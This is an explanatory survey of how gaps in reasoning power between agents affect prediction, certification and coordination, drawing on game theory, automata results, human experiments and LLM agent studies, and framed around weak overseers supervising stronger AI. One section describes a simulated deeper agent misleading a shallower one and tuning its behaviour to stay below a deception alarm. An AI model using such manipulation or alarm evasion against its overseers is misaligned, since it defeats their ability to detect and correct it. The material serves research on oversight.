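# How differences in reasoning power between agents break coordination and oversight

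## What it means for one agent to reason better than another

Agents that deal with one another rarely reason equally well, as when a chess master plays a beginner or a small AI model marks the work of a large one. Economists, logicians and AI researchers have studied how this inequality affects cooperation and supervision, mostly separately and with different ideas of what better reasoning is. The question has become practical because people now use weaker AI models, and their own judgement, to supervise AI systems that can work out more than the supervisor can.

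*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues) defines an agent as a process that uses observations, internal states, computation and resources to choose actions in pursuit of goals. Both a person and a language model that operates software tools fit this definition.

### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on other agents' choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as a situation in which at least one agent can do its best only by anticipating how others will respond. In its example, someone who wants to kick a person down a hill must consider what that person expects and how they will respond, while someone kicking a rock needs to know only the rock's weight and the slope of the ground. The agents in a game are its players. A strategy is a complete plan of what a player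 will do at every point where it might have to choose, and a payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could raise its own payoff by changing only its own strategy.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without first seeing the other's choice. Each cell in the table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

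| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more whatever the other does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. It also reduces the other player's payoff by three units. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Textbooks use different numbers, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, but players rank the four outcomes in the same order, so the argument for defecting is the same. Promising to cooperate doesn't change this, because a player who believes the other's promise still earns more by defecting.

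In a pure coordination game, the players want the same thing but can still fail to get it. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road each get 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the payoffs favour neither. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists the side of the road among the local conventions that a self-driving car has to understand. Making one equilibrium better for both players doesn't quite remove the difficulty. In a version called Hi-lo, the players get 10 each if both pick the high option, 1 each if both pick the low one, and nothing if they differ. Sensible players would surely both pick high, but both picking low is also an equilibrium, because a player who is convinced that the other will pick low does best to pick low too. A player's best choice therefore depends on what it believes about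 its partner.

Standard game theory largely takes the ability to form such beliefs for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an economically rational player as one who can rank outcomes, calculate which actions probably lead to which outcomes, and choose accordingly. A player's reasoning power is how far it can carry out that calculation.

### Four meanings of reasoning power

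Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "I think that you think" that an agent takes. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) presents a game designed to make these steps visible. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. A player who doesn't think about the other asks for 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and one who expects 18 asks for 17. Of the 108 students who played this version, 74 percent chose 17, 18 or 19, and nearly all of those explained their choice with this kind of reasoning. Almost nobody went further. Economists call this pattern level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps.

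A computing budget is the time, memory or length of proof that an agent may use before it has to act. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that reads its opponent's source code and looks for a proof that the opponent will defect. If it finds one within a set number of characters, it defects; otherwise it cooperates. Against an opponent whose code is just an instruction to defect, a budget of 10 characters is too small for any proof, so the program cooperates and, on the payoffs above, gets −1. With a budget of a billion characters, the same program finds the proof against the same opponent, defects and gets 0.

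Logical strength concerns which statements an agent's axioms allow it to prove, given unlimited time. Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency (assuming it is consistent), however long the proof. A larger system that includes Peano Arithmetic's consistency as an extra axiom can prove that statement in one line. Löb's theorem, a related result, prevents a system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true.

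General capability is how well an agent does across a wide range of tasks, and it is what people usually mean when they call one AI model stronger than another. A pocket calculator, an example from Hyland and colleagues, does the arithmetic it supports as well as anything could, but it cannot prove a theorem. They call such an agent narrow, which is different from weak. A child who makes mistakes in long division has far more general capability than the calculator.

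An agent can reason better than another in one respect and worse in another. Suppose one proof-searching program has rich axioms and a budget of ten characters, and a second has only Peano Arithmetic and a budget of a billion. The second can prove that an always-defecting opponent will defect, while the first can prove nothing. If both had ample budgets, however, only the first could prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Computing budget also combines different resources, such as time and memory. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess program that stores the best move it has found for each position it has met with an engine that calculates ahead from the current position. More time during a game helps only the engine, and more memory for past positions helps only the program that stores them.

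One agent can also reason better than another in only one domain. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows quite well what it will not do outside the game.

### Information and goals

An agent can seem to reason better than another when it only has more information. A card player who has glimpsed an opponent's hand will predict that opponent well without thinking any harder. Chess rules this out because it is a game of perfect information, meaning that each player knows everything that has happened so far. A master's advantage over a beginner therefore cannot come from hidden facts about the position. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, points out that anyone with enough paper could in principle carry out by hand the computations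 of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and so arrive at its moves. That is correct, and it means the gap is one of computing budget, which unlimited time would close. Still, information and reasoning are not perfectly separable, because a master also remembers thousands of earlier games, and whether that memory counts as knowledge or reasoning is partly a matter of definition.

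Differences in goals are also separate from differences in reasoning power. Two flawless reasoners both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because of the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish settings of pure common interest from settings of mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment become distinct problems. A strong and a weak negotiator may fail to agree on a price because no price suits both. To show that the gap in reasoning power caused the failure, an experimenter has to hold the information and payoffs fixed, change only the reasoners, and check whether the result changes.

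### Predicting a stronger player

A gap in reasoning power can cause an agent to fail when it tries to predict, certify, or coordinate with another agent. Prediction is the easiest of the three to study, and it is more feasible than it may seem.

Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move next could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict its moves exactly, at least not without machine help. This argument applies only to games too complicated to play perfectly. In noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult already knows the best moves, so a superhuman opponent could not play any better.

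In Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, explains that he could predict Kasparov would win a chess game even though he couldn't predict Kasparov's next move. His guess at the move would be the same for any lesser grandmaster, since in either case he could only look for the best move he himself could find. He could predict the win because he knew what Kasparov was trying to achieve and that Kasparov was good enough to achieve it. Similarly, a passenger whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't foresee the turns but can be confident of the destination. If the passenger is wrong about where the friend wants to go, the friend's driving skill gives no reason for that confidence.

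Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show what believing that an agent is competent adds to predictions of its moves. An observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast of each move is the same for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should infer that it has found a good move, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

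Chess players put numbers on this sort of forecast with the Elo rating, a score whose differences predict results. If d is the number of points by which a player trails the opponent, the formula is

p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

A player 400 points behind has p = 1/(1 + 10) = 1/11, and so wins about 9 percent of the time. A player 200 points behind wins 24 percent of the time, and a player 800 points behind wins 1 percent. The 400 in the formula was chosen for convenience. According to course notes in the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), American chess officials already treated 200 points as the width of a class of players, and Arpad Elo scaled his system so that a player with a 200-point lead would win about three games in four.

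Strictly, p is an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, so 9 percent could also mean 18 draws and 82 losses in a hundred games. The formula also fits some populations better than others. The statistician Arthur Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it against about 2.1 million games between people rated 2,000 or more and found that underdogs do somewhat better than it predicts. For a player rated 2,400 against Magnus Carlsen at 2,872, the formula gives an expected score of about 0.06. Berg's fitted model adds 0.09 if the weaker player has the white pieces, and less than half of that addition comes from moving first. Berg warns that the estimate is less reliable for someone with a rating as extreme as Carlsen's. In nearly 100,000 games between chess engines, underdogs did worse than predicted. AI researchers also use Elo points to express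 the capability gap between two models, but a rating gap summarises results in a particular game among a particular set of players, so 400 points in one setting need not mean the same as 400 points in another.

### Certifying and coordinating

Certifying a statement about an agent or its answer means establishing that the statement is true, by proof or by a reliable test. Certifying an answer means checking one output. For example, if a master announces checkmate, a beginner who knows the rules can confirm it by trying every legal reply. Certifying a reasoner means establishing that an agent will be right, or safe, in general, including in positions nobody has seen. The beginner's confidence that the master will win falls short of this, because it rests on a record of past games of the same kind and on a goal that is clear from the rules of chess.

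An agent may be able to certify another agent without being able to predict its actions. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched, which gave them good grounds to believe it would play to win. Arbital extends this point to any agent that has to approve the design of a more capable one, which it must do without knowing the new agent's exact outputs. Any guarantee must therefore cover whatever the new agent does. It is harder to determine whether a weaker reasoner can ever obtain such a guarantee than whether it can predict the next move.

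Coordinating means choosing actions that fit together, which can require knowing little about the other agent. A driver on a narrow road needs to know which side an oncoming driver will take, but nothing else about how that driver thinks.

### Two separate claims

The general worry about agents with unequal reasoning power combines two claims, and neither is an established law. The first is that a weaker reasoner cannot certify a stronger one. Scalable oversight methods, which are meant to let a weaker overseer reliably supervise a stronger AI system, would be evidence against this claim if they kept working as the capability gap widened. The second is that agents with equal reasoning power fail to coordinate when each makes a wrong assumption about the other. In a small example from the shekel game, two players who each reason two steps deep both assume the other reasons one step deep. Both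 ask for 18, so neither gets the bonus and each receives 18. If one had asked for 20 and the other for 19, they would have received 20 and 39.

Neither claim implies the other. The two shekel players are equals, so they would still fail even if weak reasoners could easily certify strong ones. Conversely, a beginner who could never certify a grandmaster's judgement can still pass the grandmaster safely on a narrow road if both keep to the local side. So proving that certification is impossible would not show how often unequal agents fail to coordinate, and correcting mistaken assumptions between equals would not give a weak overseer a new way to check a strong system.

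## Bounded players: when thinking further wins and when it does not

In the shekel game, a player earns the bonus only by reasoning exactly one step further than the other player. Whether deeper reasoning helps depends on the game and on how well a player judges how deeply the others reason. The benefit of a larger computing budget also depends on the game. In some games a player with more memory wins easily, in others it needs an enormous memory advantage to win anything, and in a few the extra memory makes it do worse.

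### Guessing two thirds of the average

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to choose a number from 0 to 100. The person whose number came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average won 20 German marks (about 13 dollars at the time), and everyone else won nothing. In four of her ten sessions, the fraction was two thirds.

A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, and so chooses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to have reasoned like this chooses 22.2, and one more step gives 14.8. After n steps the choice is

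50 × (2/3)^n

which approaches 0 as n grows. Zero is also the only Nash equilibrium. If everyone settled on some set of choices with a highest number above zero, whoever chose that number would be above two thirds of the average and could improve their chances by going lower.

A player can also reach zero without guessing the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so two thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and a rational player has no reason to choose anything higher. If everyone is rational and knows that the others are, nobody has a reason to go above 44.4, and each further level of knowledge about the others' rationality lowers the limit again, to 29.6 and so on. Reaching zero requires common knowledge of rationality, meaning that everyone knows that everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

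None of the 67 people in the two-thirds sessions chose zero in the first round. Their average choice was 36.7, which put the target at about 24.5. Around a quarter chose a number close to 22.2, the two-step choice. No more than a tenth of the players went three or more steps in any of Nagel's three versions of the game. The table compares the choice at each depth of reasoning with the target.

| Steps of reasoning | Choice | Distance from the target of 24.5 |
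|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 24.5 |

A three-step player would have lost to a one-step player, and a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium would have done barely better than one who didn't think about the others at all. The best choice is always one step beyond the average of everyone else. The equilibrium player makes no logical error but wrongly assumes that the other players have made the same deductions.

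A person who can reason ten steps can also stop at two, so this isn't really an argument against being able to think far ahead. A player loses the prize by misjudging where the others will stop. With only two players, that estimate is unnecessary. The average lies midway between the two numbers, and two thirds of it is always nearer the lower one, so a player who chooses zero cannot lose, however far ahead the other thinks.

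Nagel's groups played four rounds and saw the average after each. In the two-thirds sessions, the median choice fell from 28–35 in the first round to 3–10 in the fourth. Nagel found little sign that people had learned to think more deeply. When steps are counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two. People approached the equilibrium because their starting point kept dropping. A group can therefore end up close to where perfect reasoners would be, even if none of its members reasons further than they did at the start.

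### A mixture of depths

In the simplest level-k theory, each player believes that everyone else is exactly one step behind, which can hardly be right in a mixed group. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, published in 2004, proposed a more plausible belief. In their model, players who take no steps choose at random, and a player who takes k steps makes the best reply to a mixture of players who take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts, with an average of τ steps:

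f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

A player at step k doesn't imagine anyone as deep as itself. It takes the true shares of the shallower players and scales them up so that they add to one. Its belief about the share of players at a lower step h is therefore

g_k(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1))

Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits the data from many games. In their model, that average means about 22 percent of players take no steps, 33 percent take one, 25 percent take two and 13 percent take three.

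With these beliefs, a one-step player still chooses 33.3. A two-step player believes that 40 percent of the others take no steps and 60 percent take one, expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and chooses 26.7. A three-step player chooses 23.9 and a four-step player 22.8. The choices level off just above 22 instead of falling towards zero, because each extra step brings a player's beliefs closer to the real mixture of people. In this model the group average is about 33.5 and the target is 22.3, so the deepest reasoners come closest. They would lose only if they misjudged how common shallow players are.

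Both theories need someone to decide how many steps of reasoning each player uses, and that is often a guess. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) applies the cognitive hierarchy to a human defending a cloud computing system against an automated attacker. It puts the human at one step and the bot at zero, and states that this is an assumption about who is more sophisticated, not a finding from the recorded actions.

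### Exploiting a shallower player

In a single round of the guessing game, nobody can influence what the others believe. When the same two players meet repeatedly, a deeper player can choose its actions partly for their effect on the shallower player's beliefs. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this with computer agents that play 12 rounds of an ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

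The receiver in these simulations believes that it faces one of three simple senders. Two of them want to keep at least a minimum amount, 0.1 for one and 0.5 for the other. They open with an offer close to zero and raise it each time the receiver refuses, until they reach their limit. The third picks each offer at random. The receiver infers which sender it faces using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence. It holds out for more against a sender that can raise its offers. It accepts any offer from a random sender, because refusing achieves nothing.

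A deeper sender models this receiver, including how the receiver's beliefs will change. It opens with a fairly high offer, which neither of the bargaining senders would likely make. The receiver concludes that the sender is making offers at random and starts accepting everything, and the sender then cuts its offers sharply. According to Alon and colleagues, the sender keeps between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expects.

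The low offers don't make the receiver change its mind because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. Every particular sequence of 12 offers from that sender therefore has the same probability, (1/11)^12, whether the offers are high or low. The low offers are not evidence against the random sender, and the high opening offer is still strong evidence against the other two. The receiver applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its list of possible senders doesn't include the one it is facing.

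The receiver also cannot easily add the missing sender to its list. The deeper sender's plan depends on what the receiver believes, so the receiver's model of the sender would have to include the sender's model of the receiver, which would in turn have to include the receiver's model of the sender. Alon and colleagues attribute the problem to this self-reference and argue that every framework with a finite number of levels has the same problem. A receiver that reasoned more deeply could see through this sender but would be just as vulnerable to an even deeper one.

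The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Suppose the sender offers 0.2 or less in all 11 rounds after the first. A random sender would do that with probability (3/11)^11, which is less than one in a million, even though it is equally likely to produce any exact sequence of offers. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver a separate check that compares what it observes with what it would expect given its beliefs. When the two differ too much, the receiver stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, which may involve refusing offers even when that lowers its own payoff. A sender that foresees this has a reason to be less greedy. In the ultimatum game and in a second game of pure conflict, agents with this check were exploited less and the results were more equal.

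Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the check has limits. A deep enough sender can also model the alarm and stay just below its threshold, although it can then take less. An alarm that is too sensitive also makes a player suspect honest partners of deception. The manipulation depends on a conflict of interest. When the players share a goal, the deeper one usually has no reason to mislead the other, and influences it mostly by revealing things it didn't know.

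### Limited memory

Computing budget is easier to measure than depth of reasoning, and game theorists usually measure it by describing a strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, including a starting state. Each state prescribes an action, and a rule determines the next state from the current state and the other player's last action. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* defines a strategy's complexity as the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out.

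Always Defect needs one state. Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Grim Trigger also needs two, because it cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Abraham Neyman and Ariel Rubinstein brought automata into the study of repeated games in the mid-1980s, Neyman by limiting how many states a player could have and Rubinstein by assuming that players try to avoid extra states.

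Neyman showed that limited memory can help both players. Suppose two flawless reasoners play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from the earlier table. Both defect in the tenth round because nothing follows it. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore brings no reward in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Suppose one player uses Grim Trigger. The other earns 20 by cooperating in all ten rounds, 21 by defecting only in the last, and at most 19 by defecting any earlier. Defecting only in the last round is therefore the one profitable deviation, and it takes ten states because the player must count the nine rounds before it. An automaton with fewer states can do no better than cooperate throughout. If both players have between two and nine states, two Grim Triggers are therefore in equilibrium, and each player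 earns 20, whereas the flawless reasoners earned 0. If only one player can count to ten, it earns 21 and the other earns 17.

Extra memory would seem most valuable in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching pennies is the standard example. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point to the other if they differ. A player who chooses each side with probability one half breaks even on average against any opponent, so the value of the game is zero.

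Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that to keep an advantage in such games as both automata grow, a player needs an automaton with exponentially more states than the opponent's. If the sizes of both automata grow without limit, the average payoff approaches the value of a single round, even when one automaton's number of states is always the square, the cube or some other fixed power of the other's.

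Matching pennies makes the reason fairly clear. Suppose the smaller player tosses a coin n times in private and then repeats the results forever, which takes n states. An opponent that has stored the whole sequence can win every later round. But there are 2^n possible sequences, and an automaton needs a separate state for each thing it might have to remember. If the smaller player has 20 states, the larger one needs about a million to store every possible sequence. With 400 states, the square of 20, it can store fewer than nine of the tosses. Mathematicians have shown that an automaton whose number of states is 2^n times some power of n can beat every n-state automaton in all but finitely many rounds, and that one with far fewer than 2^n states cannot.

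A weaker player in a pure conflict can thus protect itself by being unpredictable, without any insight into its opponent. But the theorem concerns very large automata, and a player with a few states could still lose a lot to one with ten times as many. The protection also depends on keeping the choice of automaton secret.

### When being simple is an advantage

Unpredictability protects the weaker player when interests are opposed, but when both players have something to lose, the weaker player may do better by being completely predictable. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (1989), Gilboa and Samet studied repeated games between a player limited to finite automata and an opponent with no such limit. They considered only connected automata, which the opponent can steer from any state to any other. Grim Trigger is not connected, because a single defection changes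 its behaviour permanently.

Against a connected automaton, the unlimited player can experiment without doing itself lasting damage. It can try different moves until it knows how the automaton works, and then always make the best reply. Over a long enough game, the payoff it loses by experimenting becomes negligible. Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player therefore has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative whichever automaton it meets. They also showed that the weaker player can sometimes exploit this, which they call blackmail.

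The game of chicken shows how. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives their payoffs.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the weaker player uses an automaton with a single state that always goes straight. The stronger player might test it by going straight for five rounds, crashing each time. Once the stronger player works out that the automaton will never swerve, its best reply is to swerve in every remaining round, which earns 1 point per round instead of 0. After 100 rounds, the stronger player has 95 points and the weaker player has 285. If both had swerved throughout, each would have had 200.

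The stronger player loses out because it is good at finding the best reply. An opponent unable to learn the pattern, or unwilling to act on it, would keep crashing, and the one-state automaton would earn nothing. The weaker player must also be unable to switch strategies, since an opponent that expects it to eventually swerve has a reason to keep going straight. The tactic fails if both players use it, because two automata that always go straight crash in every round.

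Blackmail of this kind relies on an outcome that both players want to avoid, and a zero-sum game has none. Gilboa and Samet proved that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton down to the amount that the automaton player could have guaranteed itself. This is compatible with Ben-Porath's theorem because the stronger player there has a larger but still finite automaton, while a player with no limit can eventually learn any fixed sequence of coin tosses, however long.

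### Equals who cannot predict each other

Two players with equal reasoning power may still be unable to predict each other. This is relevant to the claim that equals can fail because each makes a wrong assumption about the other.

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, update them by Bayes' rule and always make the best reply. They proved in 1993 that if each player initially gives even a tiny probability to the strategy the other is really using, the players will learn to predict each other and their play will come to resemble a Nash equilibrium. That condition on starting beliefs is hard to meet.

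Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, illustrated the problem with matching pennies. Suppose each player thinks the other will always play heads, always play tails, or toss a fair coin every round. If one of these is true, a player will soon learn which, and should plan to use that information, for example by switching to heads once the other turns out always to play heads. None of the three strategies includes such a switch, so each player's best reply is a strategy the other had ruled out.

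The problem recurs if that fourth strategy is added to the list. Nachbar proved that it arises for any neutral list. Roughly, a list is neutral if the same rules generate it for both players, it doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it includes trivial variants of its own members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. The list of all strategies below some limit on complexity is neutral. A player who can learn to predict every strategy on that list needs a strategy flexible enough to exploit the predictions, which makes it too complex to be on the list. So two equally able players can each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not occur.

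The theorem covers games in which every strategy available to either player is sometimes worse than an alternative. For some of these games it also requires players who care little about the future, but for matching pennies it holds however patient they are. Nachbar noted that he had shown only that failure cannot be ruled out, not that it is likely. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) narrowed the result further by requiring players to be able to learn only the strategies on the list that are optimal to play. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn their way to equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games.

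Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion by assuming that players don't know each other's payoffs. In their example, A and B play matching pennies every day for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

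Suppose A predicts that B will probably show tails. A's best reply is to show tails with certainty. If B also predicts well, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. The same thing happens whenever either player's prediction leads to a definite choice. Both can be right only if at least one of them intends to randomise.

But a perfect optimiser randomises only when its two options are worth exactly the same. Foster and Young suppose that B, after ten days, expects A to show heads with probability 0.127. B would then be willing to randomise only if

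0.127 u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy milkshake)

where u is the value that B puts on each outcome. B's tastes are fixed before play begins, and they could lie anywhere in a continuous range. Only finitely many predictions are possible after ten days of heads and tails. The probability that B's tastes satisfy the equation exactly, for any of those predictions, is zero. So on any given day, at least one of the two players is predicting badly.

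Foster and Young extended the argument to players who plan ahead, and placed no restriction on what the players initially believe or how they learn. They identified a class of games in which, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. The result depends heavily on perfect optimisation. A player in their theorem who values heads a billionth more than tails shows heads every time, and the proof doesn't apply to players who choose at random when two options are almost equally good. The failure also may not be visible from outside. If each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, both will show heads as often as equilibrium requires, but their predictions for individual rounds will still be wrong.

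The circular reasoning in matching pennies comes from conflict, since one player always wants to do what the other doesn't expect. Two drivers on a narrow road don't have this problem, because if each expects the other to keep left, both keep left and both predictions come true.

### Sorting people by intelligence

The results on automata and prediction are theorems about idealised players. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested how people of different ability play repeated games for money. Participants took a test of abstract reasoning on one day and returned on another to play. For the main comparison, the researchers put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another, without telling participants why.

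Each person played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a new partner from the same group for each game. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Mutual cooperation paid each player 48 units, and mutual defection paid each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Against a partner who uses Grim Trigger, cooperating throughout is worth 4 × 48 = 192 units on average, and defecting from the start is worth 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. Defecting therefore gains 2 units in the first round and loses 69 over the rounds that follow.

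The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in their first few games. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 percent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 percent in the lower-scoring ones. Proto and colleagues found that people in the lower-scoring groups defected more often right after a round in which both players had cooperated. They compare this to goal neglect, in which people understand and can state a rule but don't apply it.

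Results from other games in the study support this explanation. The two groups coordinated about equally well in the Stag Hunt, where neither player can gain by abandoning the best joint outcome, and in the Battle of the Sexes, where players do best by taking turns at getting their preferred result and have no reason to break the pattern. The gap between the groups reappeared in a modified Battle of the Sexes, where breaking a fair compromise brought an immediate gain of 4 units. The higher-scoring players also weren't simply nicer. When the chance of another round of the Prisoner's Dilemma was only 50 percent, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session.

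These groups contained people of similar ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) examined what happens when unequal players meet, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma with 214 people in Heidelberg. The researchers put 108 of them in sorted groups, half in higher-scoring groups and half in lower-scoring groups, and the other 106 in mixed groups. Again, nobody learned how the groups had been formed, and when the researchers asked afterwards, only one person mentioned intelligence.

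Average cooperation and earnings were higher with mixing. The less able players gained a good deal from it, and the more able players lost a little, mostly early on. In the first 20 games, compared with people in the mixed groups, those in the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22 percent less often and earned about 5.6 units less, while those in the higher-scoring groups cooperated about 10 percent more often and earned about 2.5 units more. After the twentieth game, the higher-scoring groups no longer had a significant advantage over the mixed ones, but the lower-scoring groups remained just as far behind.

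The more able players also became less forgiving in mixed groups. After a partner defected against them, they were less likely to cooperate in the next round than when they played with people of similar ability. To explain this, Proto and colleagues describe each person's strategy as an automaton that sometimes malfunctions. A player may move to the wrong state, for example by losing track of what the partner did, or may be in the right state but take the wrong action. They estimated that both errors were more common among people with lower test scores and became rarer with practice.

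Such errors weaken cooperation. If two players use Grim Trigger and one defects by accident, both then defect until another accident interrupts them, whereas two players who always defect have no cooperation to lose. In Proto and colleagues' model, where people switch to whatever strategy is doing best, more frequent errors made the population more likely to end up always defecting. Responding more harshly to defection can therefore be sensible when partners are prone to error.

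The test used in these experiments measures something closer to general capability than to depth of reasoning. The groups differed mostly in how reliably people carried out a strategy that nearly all of them could understand. The gap in ability was also modest. In Heidelberg, estimated IQs ranged from 76 to 106 in the lower half and from 102 to 127 in the upper half. Within that range, the researchers found no sign of the kind of exploitation seen in the ultimatum simulations. In mixed sessions of the 2019 study, the more able half earned more at first, but the two halves' earnings converged by the end. Cooperation in this game pays far more than a single successful defection, so an able player does better by teaching a partner to cooperate than by taking advantage of them.

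The participants in both studies generally didn't know how able their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell. More able players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners had lower scores. Knowing the scores also disrupted coordination in a Battle of the Sexes where the two outcomes paid fairly similar amounts, because the more able players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

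## Coordination between agents with mismatched assumptions

The people in those experiments had partly different goals, but even two agents with identical goals and equal reasoning ability can fail to coordinate if each is wrong about how the other will choose. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) lists wrong assumptions about other agents among six main ways a group of AI agents can break down, even when one organisation controls them all.

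### When equal depth is the mismatch

AI researchers call an agent's depth of reasoning the order of its theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how this depth affects agents with a shared goal. All the agents ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and differed only in how many steps of reasoning the surrounding software made them carry out, so the comparison varies depth while holding general capability, information and payoffs fixed.

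The orders work like the levels in level-k reasoning, but apply to games of common interest. An order-0 agent responds to the current situation without predicting its partner's choice, and an agent of any higher order k makes the best reply to what an order-(k − 1) partner would do.

In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time in each of 15 rounds. Both get 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match, so each can score at most 75. Each agent sees its partner's previous choice, and every game starts as though both had just made the same choice.

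Suppose both agents chose A last time. An order-0 agent sees that its partner chose A and switches to B. An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.

| | Two order-0 agents | Two order-1 agents | Order 0 with order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | A, A | A, A | A, A |
| Round 1 | B, B | A, A | B, A |
| Round 2 | A, A | A, A | B, A |
| Round 3 | B, B | A, A | B, A |
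| Points each after 15 rounds | 0 | 0 | 75 |

After round 1, each order-1 agent sees that its partner stayed with A, which an order-0 partner would not have done. But its order is fixed, so in all 15 rounds it expects the partner to switch and stays with A itself. Because every agent above order 0 assumes that its partner is one step behind, agents in this game are matched when their orders differ by one, not when they are equal.

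An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, so it switches, exactly as an order-0 agent does. That explains why order 0 paired with order 2 also scored 0. By the same logic, an order-3 agent would behave like an order-1 agent and coordinate perfectly with order 0, although Mu and colleagues tested no agents above order 2. Coordination in this game would therefore depend on whether one agent's order is odd and the other's even. Among the pairs tested, those one order apart scored 75 and the rest scored 0.

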